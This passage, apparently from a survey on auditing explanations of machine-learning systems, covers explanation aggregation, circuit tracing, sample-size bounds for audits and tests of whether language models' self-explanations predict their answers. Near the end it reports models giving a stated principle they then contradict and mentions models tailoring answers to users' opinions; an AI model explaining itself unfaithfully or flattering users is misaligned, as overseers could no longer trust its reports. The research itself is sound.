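An auditor could read a few well-chosen explanations in full instead of averaging many. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed a procedure called submodular pick, to go with LIME, that chooses which ones to read. The program explains every case in a dataset and gives each feature an importance, which is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across the explanations. It first picks the explanation whose features have the highest total importance, then keeps adding the one that contributes the most importance from features not yet shown, until it reaches the number the user chose. Finding the best possible selection is computationally hard, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that this step-by-step method always covers at least 63% of the importance that the best selection would.

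Suppose 100 of the lender's explanations cite at most two features each and give every cited feature a weight of 1. Income appears in 64 of them, debt in 36, length of employment in 9 and age in 1. The importances are 8, 6, 3 and 1. The procedure first picks an explanation that cites both income and debt, then one that cites employment, and then the only one that cites age, which an auditor who stopped at two would miss. Three explanations chosen at random would include the one about age only 3% of the time.

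Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on people with no training in machine learning. One classifier had learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of posts it hadn't seen. It relied partly on incidental features, such as the word "Posting" in the header, and its accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Participants saw explanations for six documents and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when the procedure had picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random. In another test, participants struck out words they thought the first classifier shouldn't use. This improved its accuracy on the web pages, and the improvement was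 larger when the procedure had picked the documents.

The procedure measures coverage by which features appear in the explanations and ignores whether each feature helped or hurt the applicant. Once it has shown an applicant whom a car loan helped, showing one whom a car loan hurt does not increase the measured coverage. The auditor also doesn't learn how common each pattern is, because the three explanations in the example represent very different numbers of applicants.

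### Sorting explanations into groups

Clustering deals with both problems by grouping similar explanations and counting the cases in each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues' SpRAy method does this for image classifiers. It computes a heatmap for each picture, scoring every pixel by its part in the decision, and then groups similar heatmaps. A person looks at each group and works out what its members have in common.

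They applied it to a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps formed four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Its accuracy on the usual test had been excellent because the test pictures carried the same tags.

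The tag formed two groups because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. Clustering depends on the measure of similarity the user chooses, so it can split one strategy into two groups or merge different strategies that highlight the same pixels. Someone has to interpret the groups and should then test that interpretation by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

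SpRAy also revealed that a second network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the borders of their pictures, which people had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The aeroplane heatmaps fell into unusually distinct groups, and changing the filling strongly affected the network's answers.

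Such successes depend on the odd group being big enough to form a cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy where data were scarce and very few pictures lacked the misleading feature. SpRAy struggled with this severe imbalance and with complex features. The few pictures without the misleading feature matter most to an auditor, because a classifier that relies on that feature is likely to get them wrong.

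### Merging rules

Explanations that state conditions, such as anchors, can in principle be combined into a readable set of rules. GLocalX, a 2021 method, starts with one local rule per case. It repeatedly merges the rules that cover the most similar cases, balancing the simplicity of the result against how well it reproduces the system's decisions.

Suppose one of the lender's rules is "refuse if income is below $25,000 and the job has lasted less than two years". It covers 200 applicants, and the network refused 190 of them. Another rule, "refuse if income is below $27,000 and there is a missed payment", covers 100 others, and the network refused 95 of them. A program could merge the two into "refuse if income is below $27,000". The merged rule is shorter, but it might cover 400 applicants, of whom the network refused 320. It would then be right 80% of the time, while each original rule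 was right 95% of the time. Most of its 80 exceptions are people like Daniel, whom neither original rule covered. If the merged rule replaces the old ones, the auditor loses the conditions that separated those people from the rest.

An auditor who can inspect the system's internals may not need to merge local rules. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, study systems that combine the outputs of many decision trees. They turn every path through every tree into a candidate rule, then use a search program to choose a small set that meets the user's requirements. A hundred trees with six levels of tests can yield 6,400 candidates. Every chosen rule occurs in the system, whereas a merged rule may combine conditions that no tree tests together. But each rule gives only one tree's vote, which the other trees can outvote. Takemura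 and Inoue present their rule sets as imitations of the system's behaviour and do not guarantee that they match it exactly.

### Fitting one model to the decisions

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human experts and often solved it by leaving out the experts' reasons. In policy capturing, a researcher gives an expert a set of cases, records the decisions and fits one linear model to them. The fitted weights are supposed to represent the expert's policy.

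This predicts decisions surprisingly well. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg even found that linear models fitted to clinicians' diagnoses tended to be more accurate about the patients than the clinicians were. A model applies the same weights every time, even when a tired or distracted person would not. But another psychologist, Paul Hoffman, had cautioned in 1960 that such a model may reproduce an expert's judgements without describing how the expert reaches them.

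One loan officer might look only at income and another only at years in the same job. If income and years in the job nearly always rise together, the officers will make nearly the same decisions, and a model fitted to either officer's decisions could put the weight on either feature. The model would predict both officers' decisions well but might give the wrong reason for both. Only decisions about unusual applicants such as Daniel, who has a low income and eleven years in one job, could distinguish the officers.

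A poor fit is just as ambiguous, because the officer may be inconsistent or may follow a consistent policy that a single set of weights can't express. For example, the fitted weight of the small car loan could be near zero, just like the signed average of its attributions.

Auditors can do the same to the lender's network by fitting a linear model or a small tree to its decisions, without reading any of the letters. Any summary of the letters should predict the decisions better than that model does. Otherwise, the auditor has no evidence that the letters added anything.

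### Merging traces from inside a language model

Explanations that trace a model's internal steps also face this difficulty, even though they don't rely on outcomes alone. Researchers can now trace a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour, for a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, call the result an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The group suggests that future work could merge the traces from many prompts.

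Averaging helps because single traces are noisy. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) compared circuits of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 32,000 connections. In each test sentence, two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere together, John then hands something over, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary". A circuit built from connection scores averaged over the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits built from single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez explain that averaging dilutes connections that score highly only occasionally. Some of those are noise, but averaging would also dilute a connection that matters in a few unusual prompts.

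Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether averaging can blend two mechanisms into one. They mixed addition problems with a task in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. On their scale, a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a baseline with the circuit disabled. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks differently. But a single circuit built from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its good scores could easily take it for a single mechanism.

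The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made several versions of each of four tasks, for example by changing the grammar or the number of people in a sentence, and built a circuit for each version. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. One circuit scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first object in a list but 0.27 when it concerned the eighth.

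Their remedy, which resembles SpRAy, is to group the prompts by their individual traces and average only within each group. This grouping separated the two versions in all 7 pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In 4 of those pairs, the new circuits clearly covered different versions, compared with 2 when the researchers grouped prompts at random. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance. It works best where the mechanisms differ most, and Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may preserve only part of a mechanism that few prompts use.

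Another option is to keep only the parts that recur across explanations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced 1,000 examples for each of six tasks in five models and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of the traces. When the parts were large blocks of the network, the shared set typically made up 89% of an individual trace. But removing a task's own shared set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. When the parts were single neurons, the shared sets mattered mainly to their own task, but they made up only about 4% of a typical trace. These figures come from one of the study's two tracing methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks.

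A component shared between explanations may also do different things on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, grouped traces of sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, the traces split according to which person the sentence names first. One component helps produce the answer in both groups, but in one it responds to a signal that roughly means "second item in a parallel pair", and in the other to more general cues about sentence structure. An aggregate that listed only components would miss this difference. Franco and colleagues summarise each group by the real trace closest to all the others, to avoid interpreting an average that matches no prompt.

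The choice of average also affects what survives. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools scores over several phrasings of one fact with the formula

pooled score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose one internal feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. An ordinary average gives both a score of 1. With ρ = ½, the steady feature still gets 1 and the sporadic one gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the sporadic one gets 2. *Circuit-Diff* reports both versions, so a reader can see whether a feature is common or occasionally strong. It also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, which may be sensible for noise but would also remove the lender's car loan.

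### Predicting cases that were left out

An auditor can test all these summaries by setting some cases aside before combining the explanations, then using each summary to predict the system's decisions on those cases. An average of SHAP scores ranks features but doesn't predict decisions, so the auditor would first have to derive a prediction from it, for example that removing the lowest-ranked features won't change the decisions.

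The cases set aside should include some from outside the usual range. The horse classifier would have passed a test on more pictures from the same collection, since they carried the same tags. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a stricter check by finding circuits on one set of images and measuring how accurate they remain on images of a different kind.

A merged set of rules can also score well overall and still fail for one group. Suppose the rules predict the lender's decisions for 970 of 1,000 applicants set aside for testing. Among the 1,000 are 50 recent immigrants with short credit files, and 25 of the 30 errors fall on this group. The rules are right 50% of the time for the immigrants and 99.5% of the time for everyone else, but the auditor would not notice without scoring the group separately. Even then, 50 people give only a rough estimate, and many groups will be smaller. Delzer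 and Bender had this problem when choosing between methods for correcting image classifiers. They found the choice unreliable because they had so few minority cases to check against.

Good predictions in every group don't establish the reasons for the decisions. The mixed circuit of Rai and colleagues did well on both of its tasks and contained two mechanisms, and a model that puts all its weight on years in the job can accurately predict the decisions of the loan officer who looks at income. To tell which reasons produced the decisions, the auditor needs cases in which the rival reasons lead to different decisions. If the files contain too few applicants like Daniel, the auditor has to make some up and submit them to the network.

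## How many explained cases must an auditor see?

Some auditors cannot submit invented applications. They have only a file of real applicants, with the decision and letter each one received, and they check the lender's reasons by comparing these cases. The number of cases they need depends mostly on how often the reasons repeat and how many applicants each reason covers.

### Estimating consistency from a sample

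Dasgupta and colleagues show how to estimate consistency from a random sample of cases. For each case, the auditor looks up the other cases in the sample that have the same explanation and works out what share of them got the same decision. The estimate is the average of these shares. If Nᵢ cases in a sample of n have the same explanation as case i, counting case i itself, and Aᵢ of those also got the same decision, then

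estimate = (1/n) × the sum over all cases of (Aᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

Subtracting 1 leaves case i out of its own comparison. If an explanation appears only once, the auditor has nothing to compare it with, so that case counts as zero in the formula.

Suppose an auditor samples ten of the lender's letters. Five refusals and one approval cite credit history, three refusals cite debt, and one refusal cites the applicant's postcode. Each credit history refusal has the same decision as four of the five other letters that cite credit history, so it scores 0.8. The approval matches none of them and scores 0. Each debt letter matches both of the others and scores 1, and the postcode letter counts as zero. The estimate is (5 × 0.8 + 0 + 3 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.7.

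The postcode letter lowered the estimate even though the auditor found nothing wrong with it. If the lender refuses everyone whose letter cites a postcode, that letter should have scored 1 and the estimate should have been 0.8. An auditor should therefore report how many explanations appeared only once, because the formula scores an unchecked explanation the same as a wrong one. The same formula estimates sufficiency if Nᵢ counts every case to which the explanation applies, whatever letter the applicant received.

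Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error. Let p be the share of all cases that receive a given explanation and q the share to which it applies. For consistency the two are equal. Then

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + ( the sum over all explanations of p × exp(−(n − 1) × q) )²

The first term accounts for chance in which cases are sampled. This matters little in a large sample, because replacing one case changes the estimate by at most 4/n. The second term accounts for explanations that appear only once in the sample. If 1% of applicants receive a certain explanation, an applicant who has it will be the only one with it about 37% of the time in a sample of 101, but less than 1% of the time in a sample of 501.

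From this they derive a simpler rule. The mean squared error is at most ε if the sample size is at least

n = (number of distinct explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

With 64 explanations and an ε of 0.1, the rule gives about 26,000 cases. Since ε is a squared error, the typical error could still be as large as 0.32, the square root of 0.1. Lowering the typical error to 0.1 requires an ε of 0.01, which raises the number of cases to about 440,000.

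An auditor who wants only the overall consistency needs far fewer cases. No matter how the applicants are divided among the 64 explanations, the sum in the second term cannot exceed 64 / (2.72 × (n − 1)). At 1,000 cases that limit is about 0.024, and the typical error is below 0.07. The simpler rule is much looser, but it correctly shows that the sample has to grow with the number of distinct explanations.

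Checking one particular explanation takes more cases. About 150 cases that share the explanation are enough to estimate its consistency to within 0.1, with 90% confidence. But if only one applicant in 500 receives that explanation, the auditor has to go through about 75,000 files to find 150 such cases.

### When no explanation repeats

If every applicant receives a different explanation, the number of distinct explanations grows as fast as the sample, so the auditor never sees enough cases. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no possible method of estimation works in this situation.

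The proof compares two programs that write explanations for the same system. Suppose there are infinitely many possible applicants and the system approves half of them. The first program gives every applicant a different explanation. The second sorts the applicants into pairs, each with one approval and one refusal, and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, which no one else receives. An explanation applies only to those who receive it. The first program therefore has a consistency and sufficiency of 1. The second scores 0.5 on both, so its explanations predict the decision no better than a coin toss. But a finite random sample has no chance of including both members of any pair. Under either program, the auditor sees each explanation only once, and no analysis of the sample can show which program wrote them.

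The result is weaker for a real lender, which has a finite number of applicants. Among a million applicants sorted into such pairs, a random sample of 3,000 would include four or five complete pairs on average, and the auditor would notice that the decisions within each pair disagreed. A sample of 300 would probably include no complete pairs.

### Reviews, census records and rounded scores

Dasgupta and colleagues tried their estimator on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model adds up a weight for each word, so the researchers knew which words mattered most. They compared four ways of highlighting words as the explanation, using samples of 1,000 reviews:

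| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the first three rows is reassuring because the first word of a review is nearly a random choice. Every explanation in the last row was unique, so the estimator returned zero, although Dasgupta and colleagues put the true value of both measures at 1.

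Sufficiency can have that true value only if no review contains all the words of another review with the opposite classification. Some reviews do, as "not great" contains "great". *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in nine of ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules. In one collection of molecules, 14% were part of a larger molecule with a different label. If a classifier reproduces those labels, no method that explains by picking out parts of the input can reach a sufficiency of 1, so when an auditor measures a low sufficiency, the task itself may be the cause. Loan applications with a fixed set of fields don't have this problem, because no complete application is part of another.

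A second experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of explanations. They trained decision trees on Adult, a standard census dataset, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each tree explained its own decisions, so the true consistency was 1 and any shortfall came from the estimator. For a tree with 64 endpoints, very few cases were enough for an accurate estimate. For one with 2,048 endpoints, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. That is a large sample, but the rule based on the number of explanations would have required about 14 million cases for a typical error of 0.1.

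More accurate explanations can also be harder to check. For one 38-year-old farm worker in the census data, an anchor with a loose precision threshold applied to 7,438 people, and the model made the same prediction for 95% of them. With a strict threshold, the anchor applied to 1,690 people, and the figure rose to 98%. But the number of people whose own explanation was the same anchor fell from 2,364 to 53. An auditor with a tenth of the records would have had about five people from which to estimate the strict anchor's consistency.

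Attributions repeat even less often, because they consist of decimal numbers. SHAP has perfect consistency by construction, but its estimated consistency on the Adult data was 0.02. Rounding the scores to two decimal places raised the estimate to 0.11, and rounding to one raised it to 0.95. The rounded scores are a new, coarser explanation, and SHAP's construction doesn't guarantee their consistency, because two people can have the same rounded scores and different predictions.

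No rounding method worked on every dataset. On a set of chess positions, rounding to one decimal place still gave zero, while keeping only the signs of the five largest scores gave 0.35. The second method gave 0.89 on the Adult data. A lender that could choose the method after seeing the results would choose the most flattering one, so the auditor should set it in advance.

Later researchers have used these measures to compare methods. *DISCRET* (2024), which presents a system for estimating treatment effects, keeps only the top few features of each attribution. It reports consistency near 100% for its own explanations and extremely low consistency for most competing methods. Some of that gap may be due to explanations that seldom repeated, which the estimator penalises even when they are accurate.

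The results also depend on who is in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885. So a lender that begins to attract richer applicants would need a new audit even if its system had not changed.

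### Explanations that cover a region

Rounding is a rough way to make explanations comparable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, instead treat each explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule for everyone in it. An anchor already has this form, since its conditions define the region and its rule is a single decision. They interpret LIME and gradients as a linear rule inside a ball of unstated size around the applicant.

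They have in mind a company that screens job applications and may be tempted to present its decisions as fairer than they are. A regulator, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, collects a random sample of cases with the decisions and explanations. The auditor gets nothing else from the company. For an explanation with region R and rule g, the local loss is the chance that the rule gives the wrong decision for someone in the region:

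local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R )

For an anchor, the local loss is 1 minus its sufficiency. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the explainability loss. This is the share of cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a threshold because an average would hide the difference between a few very inaccurate explanations and many slightly inaccurate ones. If 5% of a company's explanations are wrong for half of their region and the rest are perfect, the average local loss is 2.5%. It is also 2.5% if every explanation is wrong for 2.5% of its region. With a threshold of 10%, the explainability loss is 5% in the first case and zero in the second.

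The size of the regions determines how hard the audit is. Locality, written λ, is the smallest share of cases that falls inside the region of any one explanation. If the lender's narrowest letter covers one applicant in a thousand, λ is 0.001.

One way to carry out the audit is to divide the sample in two. The auditor takes explanations from the first part and tests each one on the applicants from the second part who fall inside its region. If enough of them do, the share for whom the rule is wrong will be close to the true local loss, and the auditor can count how many explanations exceed the threshold. All the explanations can share the same test applicants, so the second part doesn't have to grow in proportion to the first. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this works with a sample of about

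1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε₂ is the error the auditor will tolerate in the final share, and ε₁ is the tolerance around the threshold. With a γ of 10% and an ε₁ of 0.5, explanations that are wrong for between 5% and 15% of their region may count either way. The first term is the number of explanations to test, and the second is the number of applicants needed to fill their regions.

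Suppose the auditor accepts those tolerances, an error of up to ten percentage points in the final share, and a 5% chance of a larger error. The full formula then gives about 3.7 million cases if every explanation covers at least 1% of applicants, and about 36 billion if the narrowest explanation covers one applicant in a million.

### Why scattered evidence may not help

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a provider can also defeat an auditor who tries to manage with fewer cases by combining evidence across regions. Two or three applicants are too few to judge any single region, but such an auditor might hope to estimate how common bad explanations are from thousands of regions together.

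For example, two lenders might divide their applicants into many regions of equal size and give explanations of the form "we approve everyone in this region". Lender A's explanations come in three equally common kinds, which are wrong for 0%, 16% and 20% of their region. Lender B's three kinds, also equally common, are wrong for 4%, 8% and 24%. If an explanation is unacceptable when it is wrong for more than 15% of its region, two-thirds of lender A's explanations are unacceptable, but only one-third of lender B's.

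An auditor who sees one applicant from each region will find a refusal in 12% of the regions for either lender, because both sets of percentages average 12. If the auditor sees two applicants from each region, both will be refusals in about 2.2% of the regions, again for either lender, because the squares also have the same total:

0² + 16² + 20² = 4² + 8² + 24² = 656

The two lenders produce exactly the same pattern of evidence, however many regions the auditor examines. The auditor can begin to tell them apart only after seeing a third applicant from the same region.

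The proof uses longer lists, whose averages agree for higher powers as well. The more precise an answer the auditor wants, the longer the lists can be. If both tolerances are 0.01, each list has 24 entries, and an auditor who sees fewer than 24 applicants in every region learns nothing about which list the lender used. For any method of auditing, some lender and set of anchors will therefore cause a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

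c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, like the sample size that guarantees success. The exponent is slightly below 1 because, among very many regions, some will fill up by luck before a typical one does.

In both results, regions ten times smaller require roughly ten times as many cases, but the actual number remains very uncertain. For a locality of one in a million and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof show that about 12,800 cases are too few. With a 10% threshold and a 5% risk of failure, the other result shows that about 180 trillion are enough. The number needed for a particular lender could be anywhere in between, or lower, because the proof only guarantees that some lender is hard to audit. It constructs that lender's errors so that small samples don't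 reveal them. An honest lender would hardly ever make errors in such a pattern, but part of an auditor's job is to catch dishonest lenders.

### Three spheres

A lender could try to make auditing easier by issuing broader explanations, but a broad explanation may be inaccurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this conflict with an artificial population. Each case is described by d numbers, so it is a point in d-dimensional space, and all the cases lie on three spheres with the same centre. The middle sphere has radius 1, the other two are very slightly smaller and larger, and each sphere holds a third of the cases. The system refuses every case on the middle sphere and approves the rest. The explanation for a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball containing the case and a linear rule, which approves on one side of a flat boundary and refuses on the other.

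A large ball contains wide, curved pieces of the spheres, which a flat boundary can't follow. Each refused case on the middle sphere can be paired with the approved case directly outside it. The rule is right about both only if its boundary passes between them, which happens for at most a third of the pairs in a wide piece of the sphere. The rule gets at least one case wrong in each of the remaining pairs, so it is wrong for at least a third of the ball's cases on those two spheres. The same argument works for the middle and inner spheres. Either the middle and outer spheres or the middle and inner spheres contain at least half of the ball's cases, so the local loss is at least one-sixth.

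An accurate explanation needs a ball so small that the pieces of sphere inside it are nearly flat. In many dimensions, such a piece contains almost nobody. Halving the width of a small patch divides its share of the sphere by about 2 in two dimensions, 16 in five and 500,000 in twenty. The theorem states that if the local loss is below one-sixth, the ball covers at most

3^(1 − d)

of all cases, for any d of at least 5. That is one case in 81 in five dimensions and one in about 20,000 in ten. In 20 dimensions it is 3^(−19), or one in 1.2 billion. If everybody on Earth applied for a loan, such an explanation would cover about seven of them.

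The example is more extreme than it looks because, in 20 dimensions, the outer sphere's radius exceeds the middle one's by less than one part in a million. The decision therefore changes with differences that no real lender would measure. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers are just as narrow in practice, because a map of important pixels usually applies only to the picture it came from. They base this on published examples and do not measure locality. They are more optimistic about anchors for tables with few features. The farm worker's strict anchor, for instance, covered about a tenth of the census records in the test data, so an auditor could feasibly check it.

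### How far the worst case applies

Locality depends entirely on the narrowest explanation, so one letter with an unusually narrow explanation can make a lender look impossible to audit. *Learning Conditional Averages* replaces locality with the largest number of applicants that can be chosen so that none falls inside the region of another's explanation. If the auditor assumes nothing about the network, the sample needed to estimate the average decision in every region grows roughly in proportion to this number. The paper proves upper and lower bounds that differ only by logarithmic factors, and they apply directly to audits of anchors.

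A few narrow letters matter much less by this count. If an auditor can choose at most 50 such applicants, then applicants whose explanations cover no more than 0.1% of the population make up at most 2 × 0.001 × 50 = 10% of all applicants, and the auditor can accept some uncertainty about them. But if the lender's explanations cover many small, separate regions, the count is enormous, and the paper supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's negative conclusion. It also shows that an auditor who knows what the network would decide in every possible case may still need a large sample, because the average decision in a region depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

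Real regions often do overlap. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, address the related problem of whether explanations fitted to one set of cases remain accurate for new ones. Their bound includes a factor that rises from 1, when all the regions are the same, to the square root of the number of cases, when none overlap. For neural networks trained on several standard datasets, the factor grew only as about the fifth root of the number of cases, while the explanations stayed reasonably accurate. With 10,000 cases, that would be a factor of about 6, compared with a maximum of 100. They caution that their bounds become prohibitively large for data with many dimensions.

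Worst-case formulas can also be far too pessimistic. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) derives a formula for the number of samples needed to compute a certain kind of explanation accurately. For the Adult data, the formula gives about 100 billion, but 1,000 were enough in the experiments. This result is about computing explanations, not auditing them, but it is a reason to try an audit on the available data before declaring it impossible.

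The theorems assume a random sample, which makes the audit look easier than it is. People who join a campaign against a lender and pool their letters have probably been refused more often than other applicants. An auditor who measures sufficiency on their letters alone could find that almost everyone with a low income was refused, because Daniel and others like him had no reason to join. But the theorems also assume that the auditor cannot choose inputs or look inside the network, and either kind of access could reduce the number of cases needed.

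The second framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores come with neither a region nor a rule for the people in it. An auditor can still round the scores and look for repeats, but the result depends on how they are rounded.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. The explanations could still give the wrong cause, as the letter did when it cited a housing estate although the network had used only income. A larger sample of the same population would not expose this. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Two networks can respond identically to every input in an experiment and still work differently inside, so no number of such trials can reveal the mechanism, although interventions inside the network sometimes can.

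An auditor can use cryptography, instead of sampling thousands of cases, to check whether a provider made up its explanations. With the method in *ExpProof* (2025), a provider can prove that it computed an explanation correctly from its model without revealing the model. But the proof would still be valid if the provider had trained a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls a single explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the decision, it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the system could be computing. By this standard, anchors and SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A provider can therefore make its explanations more useful by vouching that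 the system is simple, or that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. An auditor who doubts that an explanation holds throughout its region still needs enough applicants from that region to test it.

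## Does an explanation of one case predict the next?

An auditor who may query the lender's network can test Anna's letter without waiting for a second applicant like her. According to the letter, the lender refused her because her income of $22,000 is below $25,000. Someone who has read it would expect the network to approve a copy of her application with an income of $30,000, provided there are no other grounds for refusal. The auditor can submit that copy to check. If people who have read the letters predict such results better than people who haven't, the letters contain some information about how the network decides.

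In this test, the reader works out what an explanation implies for another case. The test therefore suits explanations written by language models, which have no fixed list of features and don't state the region of inputs they apply to. Most of the recent experiments concern language models.

### Measuring the gain

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the system's decisions on other inputs. Researchers call it counterfactual simulatability when the other input is a changed version of the explained case. The observer, who may be a person or another language model, sees the original case, the system's answer and the changed case. The observer predicts the answer to the changed case first without the explanation and then with it, and the gain is the difference in accuracy.

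Five extra points mean more to an observer who was already right 90% of the time than to one who was right half the time. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room that was left for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they did harm. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

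(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.35

The explanations thus reduced the number of errors by about a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, each case describes a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may be about to resign. Each pair from these six consists of an original case and another record from the same data that differs from it in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as observers.

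On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. The normalized gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for one of the smaller Gemma 3 models. Some errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who always knew the most likely answer of the largest Qwen 3 model tested would still have reached a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the real observers.

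Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency, without an explanation, to expect a changed case to get a changed answer too often. One observer wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% once it had the explanation. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often to begin with and gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. An explanation might therefore help merely by making the original answer sound settled.

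### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping explanations between models that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly that she had been there for two years at most, while Sonnet's was mainly that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. In the changed case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw its own explanation, but incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

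The average difference is much smaller. These are the normalized gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With an explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation scores higher than an outsider's in every row, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the right-hand column also shows that explanations from a model with no access to the one it is explaining achieve about nine-tenths of the gain. Such an explanation can be right because the two models happen to reason alike, or just because it is a sensible account of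 the task. A normalized gain of 35% therefore shows that explanations are useful, but only the few points above the outsider's score are evidence that they draw on something private to the model.

### A principle that didn't survive the swap

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers who read it predict the wrong answer. This happened in about 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, and in under 9% for most of the larger models. The count includes pairs that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanation did not necessarily cause every error.

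In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a "principle of not taking active measures" to cause harm. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models swerved.

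The principle does not depend on gender, so it requires the same choice both times. A person who gave that reason and then chose differently would owe us an explanation, just as Schauer's donor does. Neither answer looks suspicious until someone compares them. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures of language models have this form. For instance, a model that adapts its answers to the user's opinions can sound coherent in each conversation.

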